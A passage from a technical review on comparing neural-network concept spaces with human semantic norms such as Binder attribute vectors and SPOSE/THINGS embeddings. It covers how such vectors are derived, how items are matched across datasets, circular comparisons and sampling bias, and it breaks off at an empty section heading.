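The straight-line distance from the block to the harmonica is √(6 × 3²) = √54, or about 7.3. The distance from the block to the chocolate bar is √(2 × 4²) = √32, or about 5.7, so the block is closer to the chocolate bar. If we replace the six sound attributes with their average, and taste and smell with theirs, the distance to the harmonica becomes 3 and the distance to the chocolate bar becomes 4, which makes the harmonica closer. The order reverses because the first calculation counted sound six times and flavour twice.

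If k attributes always have the same value as each other, they add k times as much to the squared distance as one of them would. The Pearson distance has a similar problem because it also adds up a term for every attribute. Comparing two RDMs with Spearman's correlation doesn't solve this problem, since the repeated attributes have already affected which pairs are closest. SPOSE largely avoids such repetition because its sparsity penalty merges duplicate dimensions, and the size of the merged dimension depends on people's choices.

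An attribute's effect on the distances also depends on how much it varies among the chosen words. If all the words name objects, most of them score near zero on the temporal attributes, which then add little to straight-line distances. With the Pearson distance, these shared low values can make the objects look more alike.

Binder and colleagues suggest dropping either "pleasant" or "happy", and using the 16 factors instead of the 65 attributes for some analyses. This reduces repetition, but the factors leave out about a fifth of the variation, and giving them equal weight is still arbitrary. When people judge similarity, they may give much more weight to whether something is food than to how bright it is. To find out, researchers would have to fit the weights to similarity judgements. Without fitted weights, a network could match people on every attribute and still have a low correlation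 with the Binder space because it weights the attributes differently.

### Ratings in Mandarin and for more words

Qiu and colleagues translated Binder's words and questions into Mandarin and collected 15 sets of ratings for each word. They replaced "banjo" with "erhu", a Chinese string instrument. Their vectors have 68 values because they kept separate ratings for hot and cold, smooth and rough, and light and heavy. The average correlation between the Mandarin and English ratings was 0.68 word by word and 0.59 attribute by attribute.

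A high correlation is easier to achieve word by word than attribute by attribute, because some attributes get low ratings for most words. Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models* with a model that predicts English ratings from random numbers. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.32 word by word, but at about zero attribute by attribute.

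Peng and colleagues also expanded the Mandarin dataset to between 30 and 35 sets of ratings per word. Over the 59 attributes they compared, the correlation with the English ratings was 0.60, almost the same as before. It was above 0.75 for shape, colour, pattern, social and pleasant, but close to zero for away and surprised. If a network matches one language's ratings for away and surprised, that is therefore weak evidence of whether it would match the other's.

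Individual Mandarin raters often disagreed, with an average correlation of only 0.19 between their ratings of the same word. The correlation was 0.37 for "cucumber" and 0.04 for "theme". Averaging over raters gives more reliable ratings. If r is the typical correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k raters as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With 30 raters, this is about 0.88 for the typical word, 0.95 for "cucumber" and 0.5 for "theme". The vectors for familiar objects may therefore be reliable even though those for some abstract words are not.

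The 672-word dataset from 2022 has 54 attributes, each rated by 30 people. Wang and colleagues report a reliability above 0.9 for every attribute, but this applies to the average of the 30 ratings, so it is not directly comparable with the low agreement between single raters in the other Mandarin study.

A much larger Chinese set covers 17,940 words but only six broad dimensions: vision, motor, socialness, emotion, time and space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A large dataset of semantic ratings and its computational extension*, collected 30 ratings per word on each dimension, again with reliabilities above 0.9. For the words in Binder's set, correlations with the matching English ratings ranged from 0.43 for motor to 0.80 for emotion. The motor correlation is low partly because the Chinese raters judged how easily they could mime a word, while Binder's raters answered questions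 about particular body parts and personal practice.

Other projects also cover more words by rating fewer attributes. *Reward as a facet of word meaning* builds on Binder's benefit, needs and drive attributes with motivation ratings for 8,601 English words, and *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) uses 11 sensorimotor dimensions. None of these larger sets has full 65-value vectors, so researchers who need one for an unrated word usually compute it from a word embedding.

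## Deriving Binder vectors from word embeddings

A derived Binder vector covers the same 65 attributes as a rated one, but its values come from a program instead of people. Researchers have produced derived vectors by fitting a regression to the 535 rated words, by correlating a word's embedding with the embeddings of the attributes' names, and by having a language model rate words on the attributes. All three methods rely on a model trained on text. They differ in how much the human ratings influence the vectors, and therefore in what a neural network's agreement with those vectors shows.

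### Fitting a regression to the rated words

Binder's words have embeddings as well as ratings, so a program can learn how the two are related. Let e be a word's embedding, typically 300 numbers, and b_k its average rating on attribute k. A linear regression predicts this rating as

b̂_k = w_k · e + c_k

where w_k is a list of 300 weights, one for each number in the embedding, and c_k is a constant. The program chooses the weights and the constant that minimise the sum of the squared errors, (b_k − b̂_k)², over the rated words. After doing this for all 65 attributes, it can turn the embedding of any other word into 65 predicted ratings.

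Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, mapped word embeddings to Binder vectors to study what information the embeddings contain. Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, extended the method to words without ratings. They first tested it on Binder's words, training on 95% of them and predicting the other 5%, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations from the attribute's mean. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the attribute's average rating for every word.

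These are the results for GloVe, a common set of word embeddings, averaged over the 65 attributes:

| Method | Mean R² |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.03 |
| Ridge regression (penalises large weights) | 0.29 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.41 |
| Nearest neighbours (averages the ratings of similar words) | 0.51 |
| Neural network with four layers | 0.61 |

Linear regression probably did so badly because it fitted 301 numbers for each attribute to only about 508 training words, and so picked up accidental patterns in those words. The choice of embedding mattered less. With the neural network, Word2Vec reached 0.60 and Numberbatch 0.65. Numberbatch adjusts its word vectors using a network of word relations that people compiled, so the vectors don't come purely from text.

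A linear formula can predict Binder vectors more accurately than a neural network. In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) used BERT, a language model that computes a different vector for a word in each sentence, and averaged each word's vectors. They then compared a neural network with a linear formula whose output they squeezed into the range from 0 to 6. The linear formula had a mean squared error of 0.57, meaning its predictions were typically off by about 0.75 points, while the neural network's mean squared error was 0.65 to 0.69. The errors may be slightly too low for both methods, because Oda and colleagues recorded the lowest error each reached on the test words at any point in training.

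BERT's vectors also improve on the older embeddings. *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (Turton, Vinson and Smith, 2020) averaged BERT's vectors for each word over 250 random sentences. The larger version of BERT reached a mean R² of 0.68, compared with 0.65 for Numberbatch. But random sentences mix different meanings of a word, such as "arm" the limb and "arm" the weapon. When the researchers hand-picked ten sentences for each word that used it in the right sense, the larger BERT reached 0.73, and a related model, RoBERTa, rose from 0.67 to 0.74. However, they used the ratings to identify the right sense, which isn't possible for unrated words.

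### Which attributes text predicts well

Accuracy differed widely between attributes, which the averages don't show. In the BERT study, R² was about 0.8 for *shape* but only about 0.3 for *slow*. The typical error for *slow* was therefore about 84% (√0.7) of the error from guessing the average every time, compared with about 45% (√0.2) for *shape*. *Toward* and *away* were also hard to predict from the older embeddings.

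Carter, Keller and Hoffman (2025), in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, review several studies of this kind. Social, causal and cognition attributes are generally easier to predict than sensory and motor ones. Among the visual attributes, predictions are good for colour and shape but poor for bright and dark. One of the studies found that predictions were worse for abstract words than for concrete ones on every kind of attribute except emotion. Carter and colleagues tried to improve the predictions for brightness by taking the model's vector for "charcoal" from the phrase "the brightness of charcoal", but the added context didn't help.

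The good result for colour doesn't show that word embeddings can predict which colour a thing has, because Binder's colour attribute doesn't record that. Text may be a poor guide to a thing's particular colour. Carter and colleagues cite work in which word vectors were bad at identifying objects by perceptual features such as being yellow.

Uneven accuracy also changes the distances between words. In a least-squares regression, the variance of the predictions is roughly R² times the variance of the real ratings, so the attribute "slow" would keep about 30% of its variance and "shape" about 80%. An attribute that varies less contributes less to the distances, so the derived space gives more weight to the attributes that text predicts well. This is a particular problem for testing a vision network, which might match people closely on brightness even though the derived vectors contain too little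 reliable information about it to show the match.

### Predictions for words outside Binder's set

The accuracy for Binder's words may not carry over to others, because his set contains groups of very similar words, such as 30 animals. A program that holds out a random 5% of the words will usually still have 28 or 29 animals to learn from, and can predict the ratings of "camel" largely from those of "horse". Utsumi (2022), in *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, avoids this by sorting 533 of the words into 20 clusters and holding out a whole cluster at a time. A random split is a reasonable test of how well the method would predict ratings for more animals, but holding out clusters is a better test for words unlike any in Binder's set.

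Turton and colleagues predicted Binder vectors for 39,707 words from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a collection of human ratings on 11 sensory and motor dimensions. Nearly all of these words lacked Binder ratings, so the researchers checked whether the attributes were related to each other in the same way as in the rated words. For each attribute, they listed its correlations with all 65 attributes, once for the rated words and once for the new ones. The two lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.985 when they came from the same attribute, compared with 0.063 when they came from different attributes.

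This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlations between attributes would stay the same if someone shuffled the predicted vectors among the words, so that "banana" got the vector for "hammer". Another check by Turton and colleagues avoids this problem by correlating the predicted values with the Lancaster ratings of the same words. They concluded that the predictions were sensible. They also found that the predicted vectors were about as good as established embeddings at estimating how similar two words are. But the predicted vectors are derived from such an embedding, so this result doesn't show that the Binder ratings added anything to it.

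More rated words would probably improve the predictions. Wang and colleagues used ridge regression to predict their ratings of 17,940 Chinese words on broad dimensions such as vision and emotion. The average correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.78 with Word2Vec and 0.88 with BERT. Ridge regression had done poorly with Binder's 535 words, so the larger set may have helped, but broad dimensions may also be easier to predict than 65 specific ones. They then estimated ratings for about 1.5 million English words without any English ratings. To do this, they used 19,424 translation pairs to learn a map from English embeddings to Chinese ones, then applied the Chinese regression.

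### Correlating a word with the attributes' names

Guo and colleagues computed Binder vectors for the objects in their CATS Net study by a shorter method. If e is the embedding of an object's name and a_k the embedding of attribute k's name, then the object's value on that attribute is

v_k = r(e, a_k)

where r is the Pearson correlation. A banana's value for colour, for instance, is the correlation between the vectors for "banana" and "colour". Repeating this for all 65 names gives a vector of numbers between −1 and 1.

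This calculation uses only the attribute names from Binder and colleagues, and no human ratings. If we subtract each embedding's mean and scale it to a length of 1, the correlation becomes a dot product, v_k = a_k · e. This is the regression formula with the constant removed and the name's embedding in place of the weights. The weights therefore depend on which word Binder and colleagues happened to choose as a label, rather than on the ratings, as they would in a regression.

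Suppose the embedding of "earplug" is (3, 1, −1, −3), and four attribute names have these invented embeddings:

| Attribute name | Embedding | Correlation with "earplug" |
|---|---|---|
| loud | 3, −1, 1, −3 | 0.8 |
| small | 1, 3, −1, −3 | 0.8 |
| large | 1, 3, −3, −1 | 0.6 |
| taste | 1, −3, 3, −1 | 0.0 |

Every vector in the example has a mean of 0 and a squared length of 20, so each correlation is the dot product divided by 20. For "loud", the dot product is 9 − 1 − 1 + 9 = 16, and 16/20 = 0.8.

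The earplug's derived vector is therefore (0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.0). A person would presumably rate it high for small and near zero for the other three. The derived value for loud is too high because people write about earplugs in connection with loud noise, although earplugs make no noise. A word embedding can closely associate an object with a property that the object doesn't have.

The value for large is wrong for a different reason. "Small" and "large" fit into most of the same sentences, so their embeddings are similar, with a correlation of 0.8 in the example. An object that correlates with one will therefore tend to correlate with the other, even though people who rate an object high on one will often rate it low on the other. Binder's list contains many such pairs of opposites, including bright and dark, fast and slow, happy and sad, and pleasant and unpleasant.

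Some of the names are also ambiguous. "Low" refers to pitch in Binder's list, but in ordinary text it is just as likely to describe a price or a temperature. The embeddings of "head" and "practice" are unlikely to reflect Binder and colleagues' special senses, and "practice" may be closer to words about football and law firms. "Drive" stands for motivation, but its embedding may be closer to words about cars. Other names are rare in ordinary text, like "biomotion", or more than one word, like "upper limb". Regression avoids these problems because it never uses the names. If the raters answered a question about pitch, the program learns to predict judgements about pitch, whatever the attribute is called.

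### How semantic projection differs

For this step, Guo and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Grand, Blank, Pereira and Fedorenko, but the method in that paper, semantic projection, is different. It places words on a line between two opposites, such as "small" and "big". If n and p are the embeddings of the words at the two ends, a word's position is

s = e · (p − n) / |p − n|

With the invented numbers, the line from "small" to "large" has the direction (0, 0, −2, 2). The earplug's dot product with this vector is 2 − 6 = −4, and dividing by the vector's length, √8, puts the earplug at −1.4. An elephant with the embedding (1, 1, −3, 1) would be at 2.8, much closer to the large end. Subtracting the embedding of "small" from that of "large" removes what they have in common, here the first two numbers, and leaves only the difference between them.

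The preprint *Semantic projection* (2018) reports that lines between opposites recover human judgements for a range of object categories and properties, including size, intelligence and danger. This supports the use of such lines but provides little evidence about correlations with single names, which leave out the subtraction that makes the method work.

Semantic projection wouldn't solve the problem for all 65 attributes, because many, such as face, music and number, have no obvious opposite. It can also work poorly for attributes that do have one, as Erk and Apidianaki (2024) found in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*. They combined lines based on contrasting words with human ratings of where words fall on those lines, and tested this on size, danger, formality and complexity. Adding the ratings markedly improved predictions, especially where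 the contrasting words alone had worked badly.

Guo and colleagues report no comparison between their derived values and Binder's ratings, although they could have made one with the 535 rated words. Without it, we can't tell how closely a derived vector resembles the one people would have produced. The method may well work for some names, such as "music", and fail for others, such as "low".

### Having a language model rate the words

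Researchers can also ask a language model for the ratings instead of computing them from embeddings. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly each attribute applies to a word. They asked about one attribute at a time and averaged the four models' answers. The prompts followed Binder's rating procedure, so an ambiguous label such as "low" should matter less than it does in a name correlation.

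The averaged answers correlated with Binder's ratings at 0.77, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for single models, and had a mean squared error of 1.07. Oda and colleagues' regression had a much lower error, but it was trained on Binder's ratings, and Kolling and colleagues did no training on them. Kolling and colleagues also calculated the correlations word by word, which is an easier test than calculating them attribute by attribute.

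A model's ratings can correlate well with human ratings and still be consistently biased. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a higher correlation than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B (0.74 against 0.69), but also a larger error (1.53 against 1.32). A new set of human ratings averaged 3.23, while the four models together averaged 2.18. The effect of such a bias on a comparison depends on the distance measure. If a model rates every word one point too low on taste, the straight-line distances between words do not change, but the Pearson distances do.

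Kolling and colleagues collected the new ratings from 921 people to find out how context affects ratings. "Knife", for example, suggests more harm in a sentence about someone cutting himself than in one about chopping vegetables. Participants rated 323 word-attribute pairs, without context and in sentences designed to strengthen or weaken the connection. The language models' ratings reached 80% of the noise ceiling without context, 81% in the weakening sentences and 75% in the strengthening ones.

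These new ratings also reduce the concern that Binder's ratings, which have been public for years, were in the models' training data. A model that had memorised Binder's ratings would do well on words without context, but memorisation would help it much less in predicting how a new sentence changes the ratings. One weakness of the test in context is that Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, also wrote the sentences.

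### What a match with a derived vector can show

A network that matches rated Binder vectors matches ratings that people gave. If the vectors come from a regression, the network matches the part of people's ratings that an embedding can predict. If they come from a language model, it matches that model's judgements, and researchers have measured how closely these resemble people's. If they come from name correlations, it matches a word embedding measured along 65 directions, and there is little reason to call the result human without a test against the ratings.

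In each case, part of the agreement may be agreement with a text model, which makes the comparison circular if the network also learned from text. If researchers derived Binder vectors from BERT and then compared them with BERT's concept space, a resemblance would be hard to avoid, because the vectors are a transformation of BERT's own. Deriving them from a different language model helps only partly, since both models learned from much the same kind of text. The version of CATS Net that uses word embeddings as its concept vectors has the same problem, because comparing it with name correlations would mean comparing word embeddings with a transformation of word embeddings.

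The standard version of CATS Net learns its concept vectors from images and categories, so the comparison isn't circular in this way. But a vision network can have the same problem if the derived vectors contain visual information. Some of Utsumi's 2022 predictions combine word embeddings with activations from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A similar classifier could match the resulting vectors because of what the two networks share, even if neither resembles people.

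Researchers can find out how serious the problem is by deriving vectors for the 535 rated words as if they had no ratings, then comparing those vectors with the human ratings. If the method is a regression, it has to be tested on words held out of the fitting. It also helps to compare RDMs as well as single attributes, because distances depend on how the errors in different attributes combine. If a method can't reproduce the distances between rated words, its distances between unrated words are a poor substitute for human data.

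Researchers can also compare the network with the raw word embedding, using the same objects. If the network matches the embedding as well as it matches the derived Binder vectors, the 65 attributes have added nothing to the match. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between CATS Net and raw word vectors, but they used the 100 categories of a different image set, so this figure can't be compared with their Binder result.

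To test name correlations, researchers could repeat the calculation with 65 random words in place of the attribute names. Projecting points onto 65 independent random directions typically preserves their squared distances to within about √(2/65), or 18%, so the derived space could look much like the raw embedding whichever words they use. If random words matched the network equally well, the match would not depend on Binder's attributes.

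Finally, a partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after removing what the word embedding explains. Let r_NB be the correlation between the network's RDM and the derived Binder RDM, r_NT the correlation between the network's RDM and the embedding's, and r_BT the correlation between the Binder RDM and the embedding's. The partial correlation is

(r_NB − r_NT × r_BT) / √((1 − r_NT²)(1 − r_BT²))

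Suppose that r_NB is 0.30 and r_BT is 0.80. If r_NT is 0.35, the numerator is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02 and the partial correlation is about 0.04, so almost all the agreement could come from the text model. If r_NT is 0.20, the partial correlation is 0.24 and most of the agreement remains. Guo and colleagues already use partial rank correlations in their brain analysis to remove the influence of the image features that go into CATS Net, and they could do the same for the word embedding.

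A partial correlation near zero would show only that the derived Binder vectors give no evidence of human likeness beyond what the raw embedding gives. The network could still be like people, because the calculation removes everything in the word embeddings, including a great deal of human knowledge.

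## Matching the objects: overlap, word senses and missing items

CATS Net has vectors for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs. SPOSE has vectors for the 1,854 objects in THINGS, and Binder's raters scored 535 words. A comparison can use only the shared item set, the concepts for which every space has a vector. To build this set, researchers decide which entries across the lists stand for the same concept, combine entries where necessary, and drop those without a match. These choices can change the correlation a great deal, even though the spaces stay the same.

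### Matching by spelling or by meaning

The simplest method is to match names with the same spelling. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, matched THINGS concepts this way to cues in the Small World of Words, a collection of the words people think of when they read a cue word. Huynh made the matching case-sensitive and excluded words with more than one meaning. Ignoring capitals would have added nine concepts, but two of those cues were personal names.

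Matching words by spelling can miss true matches and produce false ones. "Plane" is a vehicle in Binder's list. If another list calls the same thing "airplane", the match is missed, and if that list uses "plane" for the carpenter's tool, two different objects are matched.

WordNet, a database of English words, avoids both problems by giving each meaning its own identifier, so synonyms share one and a word with two meanings has two. For example, ImageNet's two crane categories, the bird and the lifting machine, have different identifiers. Both ImageNet and THINGS come with WordNet identifiers, which Guo and colleagues used to match them.

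A correctly matched object can still get the wrong vector. Guo and colleagues derived their Binder vectors by name correlation, which uses only the spelling of an object's name, so the two cranes would get identical vectors. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) avoids this by using a separate embedding for each WordNet sense, so the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball have different vectors. This is less of a problem for rated Binder vectors because the raters saw each word in a sentence, but someone still has to work out which WordNet sense the sentence conveys.

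WordNet also gives general and specific concepts separate identifiers. ImageNet's labels, as listed by the software community KDE, include "bullfrog", "tree frog" and "tailed frog". If THINGS has only "frog", none of the three will match it. This is probably one reason the two collections overlap so little. Researchers could average the three vectors to get one for "frog", much as Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the SPOSE vectors of birds in THINGS to get one for "bird". But a network that had learned "frog" as a single category might represent it differently from that average.

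Averaging is also the usual way to get from images to concepts. *Seeing What Tastes Good* averages a vision model's activations over an object's photographs in THINGS, and a language model's activations over ten sentences that contain the object's name. Averaging the vectors can give a different result from averaging the distances. Suppose one photograph of a cup has a brightness of −1 and another has a brightness of 1, and the same is true of two photographs of a spoon. The averaged vectors have the same brightness, so the distance between them is 0. The four distances between individual cup and spoon photographs are 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging the vectors removes differences between photographs that have nothing to do with cups or spoons. But it works badly if the photographs show two different meanings of a word, because the average may resemble neither.

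### How many concepts remain

Guo and colleagues found 334 concepts in both ImageNet and THINGS. Two of these had no derived Binder vector, which left 332. These are the numbers of concepts and pairs in the sets that matter here:

| Item set | Concepts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All of THINGS | 1,854 | 1,717,731 |
| THINGS and ImageNet-1k | 334 | 55,611 |
| The same, with derived Binder vectors | 332 | 54,946 |
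| THINGS, with rated Binder vectors | 155 | 11,935 |

Dropping the two concepts removes 665 of the 55,611 pairs, or 1.2%. Spearman's correlation can be calculated by rescaling the ranks in each space to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying each pair's two rescaled ranks, and averaging the products over all pairs. In a long list without ties, the rescaled ranks lie between −1.73 and 1.73, so each product lies between −3 and 3. The 665 pairs can therefore contribute at most 0.012 × 3 = 0.036 to the average in either direction. Including them would also shift the other ranks slightly, but a correlation of 0.3 would change by less than 0.05 even in the worst case, and almost certainly by much less.

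The 332 concepts in the overlap are 18% of THINGS, but their pairs are only 3.2% of all pairs, because the share of pairs is roughly the square of the share of concepts. The correlation could easily be different for the other 96.8%, which each include at least one of the 1,520 concepts outside the overlap.

Guo and colleagues could have gone beyond ImageNet's categories. For a comparison with brain scans, they needed vectors for 95 objects that weren't all among the original 1,000 categories. They froze the network's weights, gave each object a random vector of twenty numbers, and adjusted only those vectors until they worked. They repeated this 100 times for each network and averaged the resulting RDMs. Since THINGS has at least twelve photographs of every object, the same procedure could produce CATS Net vectors for all 1,854 objects. These wouldn't be quite equivalent to the original vectors,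 which the network learned together with its weights. Researchers could check the difference by relearning the 334 shared concepts in the same way.

Far fewer concepts have rated Binder vectors. *Seeing What Tastes Good* counts 155, and anyone can repeat the match from the public lists. Binder's list has only 534 different words because "used" appears twice, as a verb and as an adjective. *Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) reports the same results whichever of the two entries it keeps.

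Most of Binder's words have no match in THINGS because they don't name the kind of object it contains. Of the 275 that Binder and colleagues class as concrete objects, 52 name people or groups of people, such as "mayor" and "jury", and 40 name natural scenes, places or buildings. The other 183 name animals, plants, body parts, foods, tools and similar things. If most of the 155 matches come from these, THINGS covers them well, and better matching would add few concepts. Getting many more would require new ratings.

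A comparison that also requires an ImageNet category would keep only about 28 of the 155 concepts, or 378 pairs, if ImageNet covers them at the same rate as the rest of THINGS. Learning new CATS Net vectors for all 155 would avoid this loss and allow a test against ratings that people actually gave.

### How the mix of objects changes the correlation

In this invented example, a network and people each place six objects on a line. The two placements are the same except that the cow and the horse are swapped.

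| Object | Network | People |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| cow | 3 | 7 |
| horse | 7 | 3 |
| hammer | 40 | 40 |
| saw | 48 | 48 |

The four animals have these distances:

| Pair | Network distance | Rank | Human distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog–cow | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| cat–cow | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| cow–horse | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| dog–horse | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
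| cat–horse | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Four pairs differ by three ranks, so Σd² = 36 and ρ = 1 − 216/210 = −0.03. The two spaces have almost no correlation among the animals alone.

With the hammer and saw included, there are 15 pairs. All eight animal–tool distances are at least 33 in both spaces, while no distance within a category is more than 8. The swap changes four of the animal–tool ranks by one each, so Σd² rises only to 40. But the formula now divides by 15 × (15² − 1) = 3,360, and ρ = 1 − 240/3,360 = 0.93. The animals' positions haven't changed, and the correlation is high because animals are far from tools in both spaces.

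The same thing happens in large sets. Suppose that half the objects are animals and half are tools, and that both spaces put every animal–tool pair farther apart than any pair within a category, but their rankings are otherwise unrelated. About half of all pairs are then within a category, with an average rank at the 25th percentile, and the other half have an average rank at the 75th. Both averages are 0.25 from the middle, which gives a covariance of 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance of evenly spread percentiles is 1/12, so ρ = 0.0625 × 12 = 0.75.

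Under these assumptions, ρ = 3wb, where w is the share of pairs within a category and b is the share between categories. With 90% animals and 10% tools, w is 0.82, b is 0.18 and ρ falls to 0.44. A researcher could report 0.75, 0.44 or zero for the same two spaces, depending on whether the set was evenly split between animals and tools, mostly animals or only animals.

The high correlation reflects a real similarity, since both spaces separate animals from tools, but it provides no evidence that the network distinguishes a cow from a horse as people do. Two studies that use different sets of objects can also get different correlations even if their networks are the same.

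### Why objects are rarely missing at random

Whether an object is missing usually depends on what kind of object it is, so the loss can change the mix of objects and bias the correlation. Losing objects at random would leave the mix about the same and make the correlation less precise, but not biased.

When Huynh matched THINGS to the word-association list, 87.1% of natural kinds (such as animals and plants) remained, compared with 62.1% of artifacts. Many artifacts have names of more than one word, such as "hot-air balloon", but this explains only part of the gap, which shrank from 25.0 to 18.5 percentage points among single-word names. Rarity doesn't explain the gap, because it was 26.4 points among the quarter of concepts with the rarest names.

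Huynh traces the bias to how researchers built the list of cues. They started with words from earlier association and feature-listing studies, then added frequent responses. This favored words that come easily to mind. People had given all 1,245 matched concepts as responses at least once, but had never given 21% of the others. Accounting for response frequency reduced the estimated effect of being an artifact by 35%. The rest is unexplained, so restricting a set to common, single-word names would not make it representative.

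If a collection began with 1,000 natural kinds and 1,000 artifacts, a bias of this size would leave 871 and 621. Natural kinds would make up 58% of the set, and there would be about twice as many pairs of natural kinds as pairs of artifacts. But the share of mixed pairs would fall only from 50% to 49%, and the correlation in the simplified example would still be 0.75. The bias matters more if a network matches people better on natural kinds than on artifacts, because the natural kinds count for more.

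The overlap with ImageNet may well have the opposite bias, because so many of ImageNet's animals are particular species that they could fail to match everyday names in THINGS more often than artifacts do. Binder and colleagues took 141 of their nouns from another research project and added 293, partly to compare types of categories. They included 20 musical instruments. These make up 11% of the 183 names that fit THINGS best, surely more than their share of everyday objects.

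Researchers can examine such biases directly, because every THINGS object has a SPOSE vector and many ratings. *THINGSplus*, an extension of the database, includes ratings of how natural, heavy, pleasant and easy to hold each object is. Comparing the 332 overlapping concepts with the other 1,522 on these ratings would show how the two groups differ. To test whether these biases affect the correlation, researchers could compare SPOSE with a vision network that can process all the THINGS photographs, once on all 1,854 objects and once on the 332. A large difference between the two results would be a reason for caution about findings from the smaller set, at least for similar networks.

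### Filling in missing vectors

Dropping unmatched objects is reasonable when there are few, as with the two that lack derived Binder vectors. It's important to drop them from every comparison, so that a network's correlations with SPOSE and Binder don't differ just because they were computed on different objects. When many objects are missing, researchers may prefer to estimate their vectors, or to estimate the missing similarities directly.

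A regression can predict an object's 49 SPOSE values from a network's activations for its photograph. It is fitted to the 1,854 THINGS images, whose SPOSE vectors are known, and can then predict vectors for any other image, with negative values set to zero. Researchers tested this with 53 networks. Versions of CLIP, a type of network trained to match images with their captions, performed best, and combining predictions from eight networks worked better still.

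The combined predictions did well on new sets of varied objects. For 48 new photographs of THINGS objects, the predicted similarities correlated at 0.86 with similarities based on people's newly collected odd-one-out choices. For 48 objects outside THINGS, the correlation was 0.90. It ranged up to 0.84 on three older image sets, for which people had judged similarity in other ways. On the original THINGS images it was 0.93, but there the predictions were compared with SPOSE's own similarities instead of new human choices.

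The predictions were much worse when all the objects in a set came from one category (animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables). No correlation exceeded 0.54, and comparing a network's raw activations with people's judgements usually worked better. This fits the invented example, where agreement about broad categories hid the disagreement about animals. SPOSE's training data also contain few comparisons within a category, so the regression has little to learn from about those finer differences. Predicted vectors may be a reasonable substitute for testing whether a network separates animals from tools, but they are a poor one for studying how it arranges animals.

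Language models can also fill in missing attributes. *Seeing What Tastes Good* uses the McRae norms, lists of features that people wrote down for 541 concepts. Such lists can omit features that an object has. For example, people mentioned teeth for "tiger" but not for "cat". The researchers asked GPT-4o which of 278 features apply to each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. The number of objects marked as tasting good rose from 28 to 335, partly because there were more objects and partly because the model filled gaps in the lists. For the ten features checked, GPT-4o's answers matched 94–100% of the features people had listed. This check can detect features the model wrongly omitted but not ones it wrongly added.

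### When predicted vectors make a comparison circular

Huynh proposes accepting vectors fitted to human judgements as a human reference and rejecting vectors fitted to text. This rule works for SPOSE itself but is hard to apply to predicted SPOSE vectors, which are only partly based on human judgements. The regression that predicts them learned its weights from those judgements, but for an object outside THINGS, everything specific to that object came from a network's activations.

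Comparing CLIP with vectors predicted from its own activations would be circular, as would comparing BERT with Binder vectors derived from BERT. Predicting the vectors with a different network only partly solves this, because two networks trained on similar images may both group objects by background or texture. CATS Net gets its image features from ResNet50, which was trained on ImageNet, so vectors predicted with another ImageNet classifier would be a particularly bad human reference for it.

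As with derived Binder vectors, researchers can measure the problem by holding out some objects that have real vectors when they fit the regression. Suppose that, for these objects, a network correlates at 0.30 with the real vectors and 0.45 with the predicted ones. Some of the difference could be due to the regression smoothing out noise in the real vectors, but it would be unwise to treat 0.45 as agreement with people.

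People can also supply the missing SPOSE vectors. In the same research on predicting these vectors, 763 participants rated images on the 49 dimensions. Similarities calculated from their ratings correlated at 0.80 with people's choices for the new photographs and at 0.84 for the new objects. These correlations are slightly lower than those for the best network predictions, and the ratings cost more to collect, but comparing a network with them isn't circular.

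### Reporting by category and resampling objects

However researchers handle missing objects, they can report separate correlations for pairs within a category and pairs between categories. THINGSplus sorts objects into 53 categories and rates how typical each object is of its category, so researchers could also check whether a result depends on atypical objects. Small categories give unreliable correlations, since ten objects make only 45 pairs. Some objects also belong to more than one category. Even so, a separate correlation for animals would reveal the problem in the cow and horse example.

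A second check is to resample the objects. A program draws 332 objects at random from the set of 332, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After several thousand rounds, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. The program should draw objects instead of pairs, because every object belongs to 331 pairs and one unusual vector affects them all. It should also leave out pairs of the same object drawn twice. These have zero distance in both spaces and would raise the correlation, especially in small categories.

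Confidence intervals can be much wider when objects are resampled instead of pairs. Guo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.24 between CATS Net and word vectors for 100 categories, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.37. Treating the 4,950 pairs as independent would give an interval of only about 0.21 to 0.27. The wider interval suggests that they resampled categories, which is the right approach.

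Ordinary resampling keeps roughly the same mix of objects, so it can't correct a biased set. Researchers can instead draw objects in the proportions found in THINGS, or in several different proportions to see how much the correlation changes. This helps only with categories that have enough members in the shared set. If the set contains no musical instruments, for example, resampling can't show whether the network arranges them as people do.

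## Comparing spaces with different numbers of dimensions

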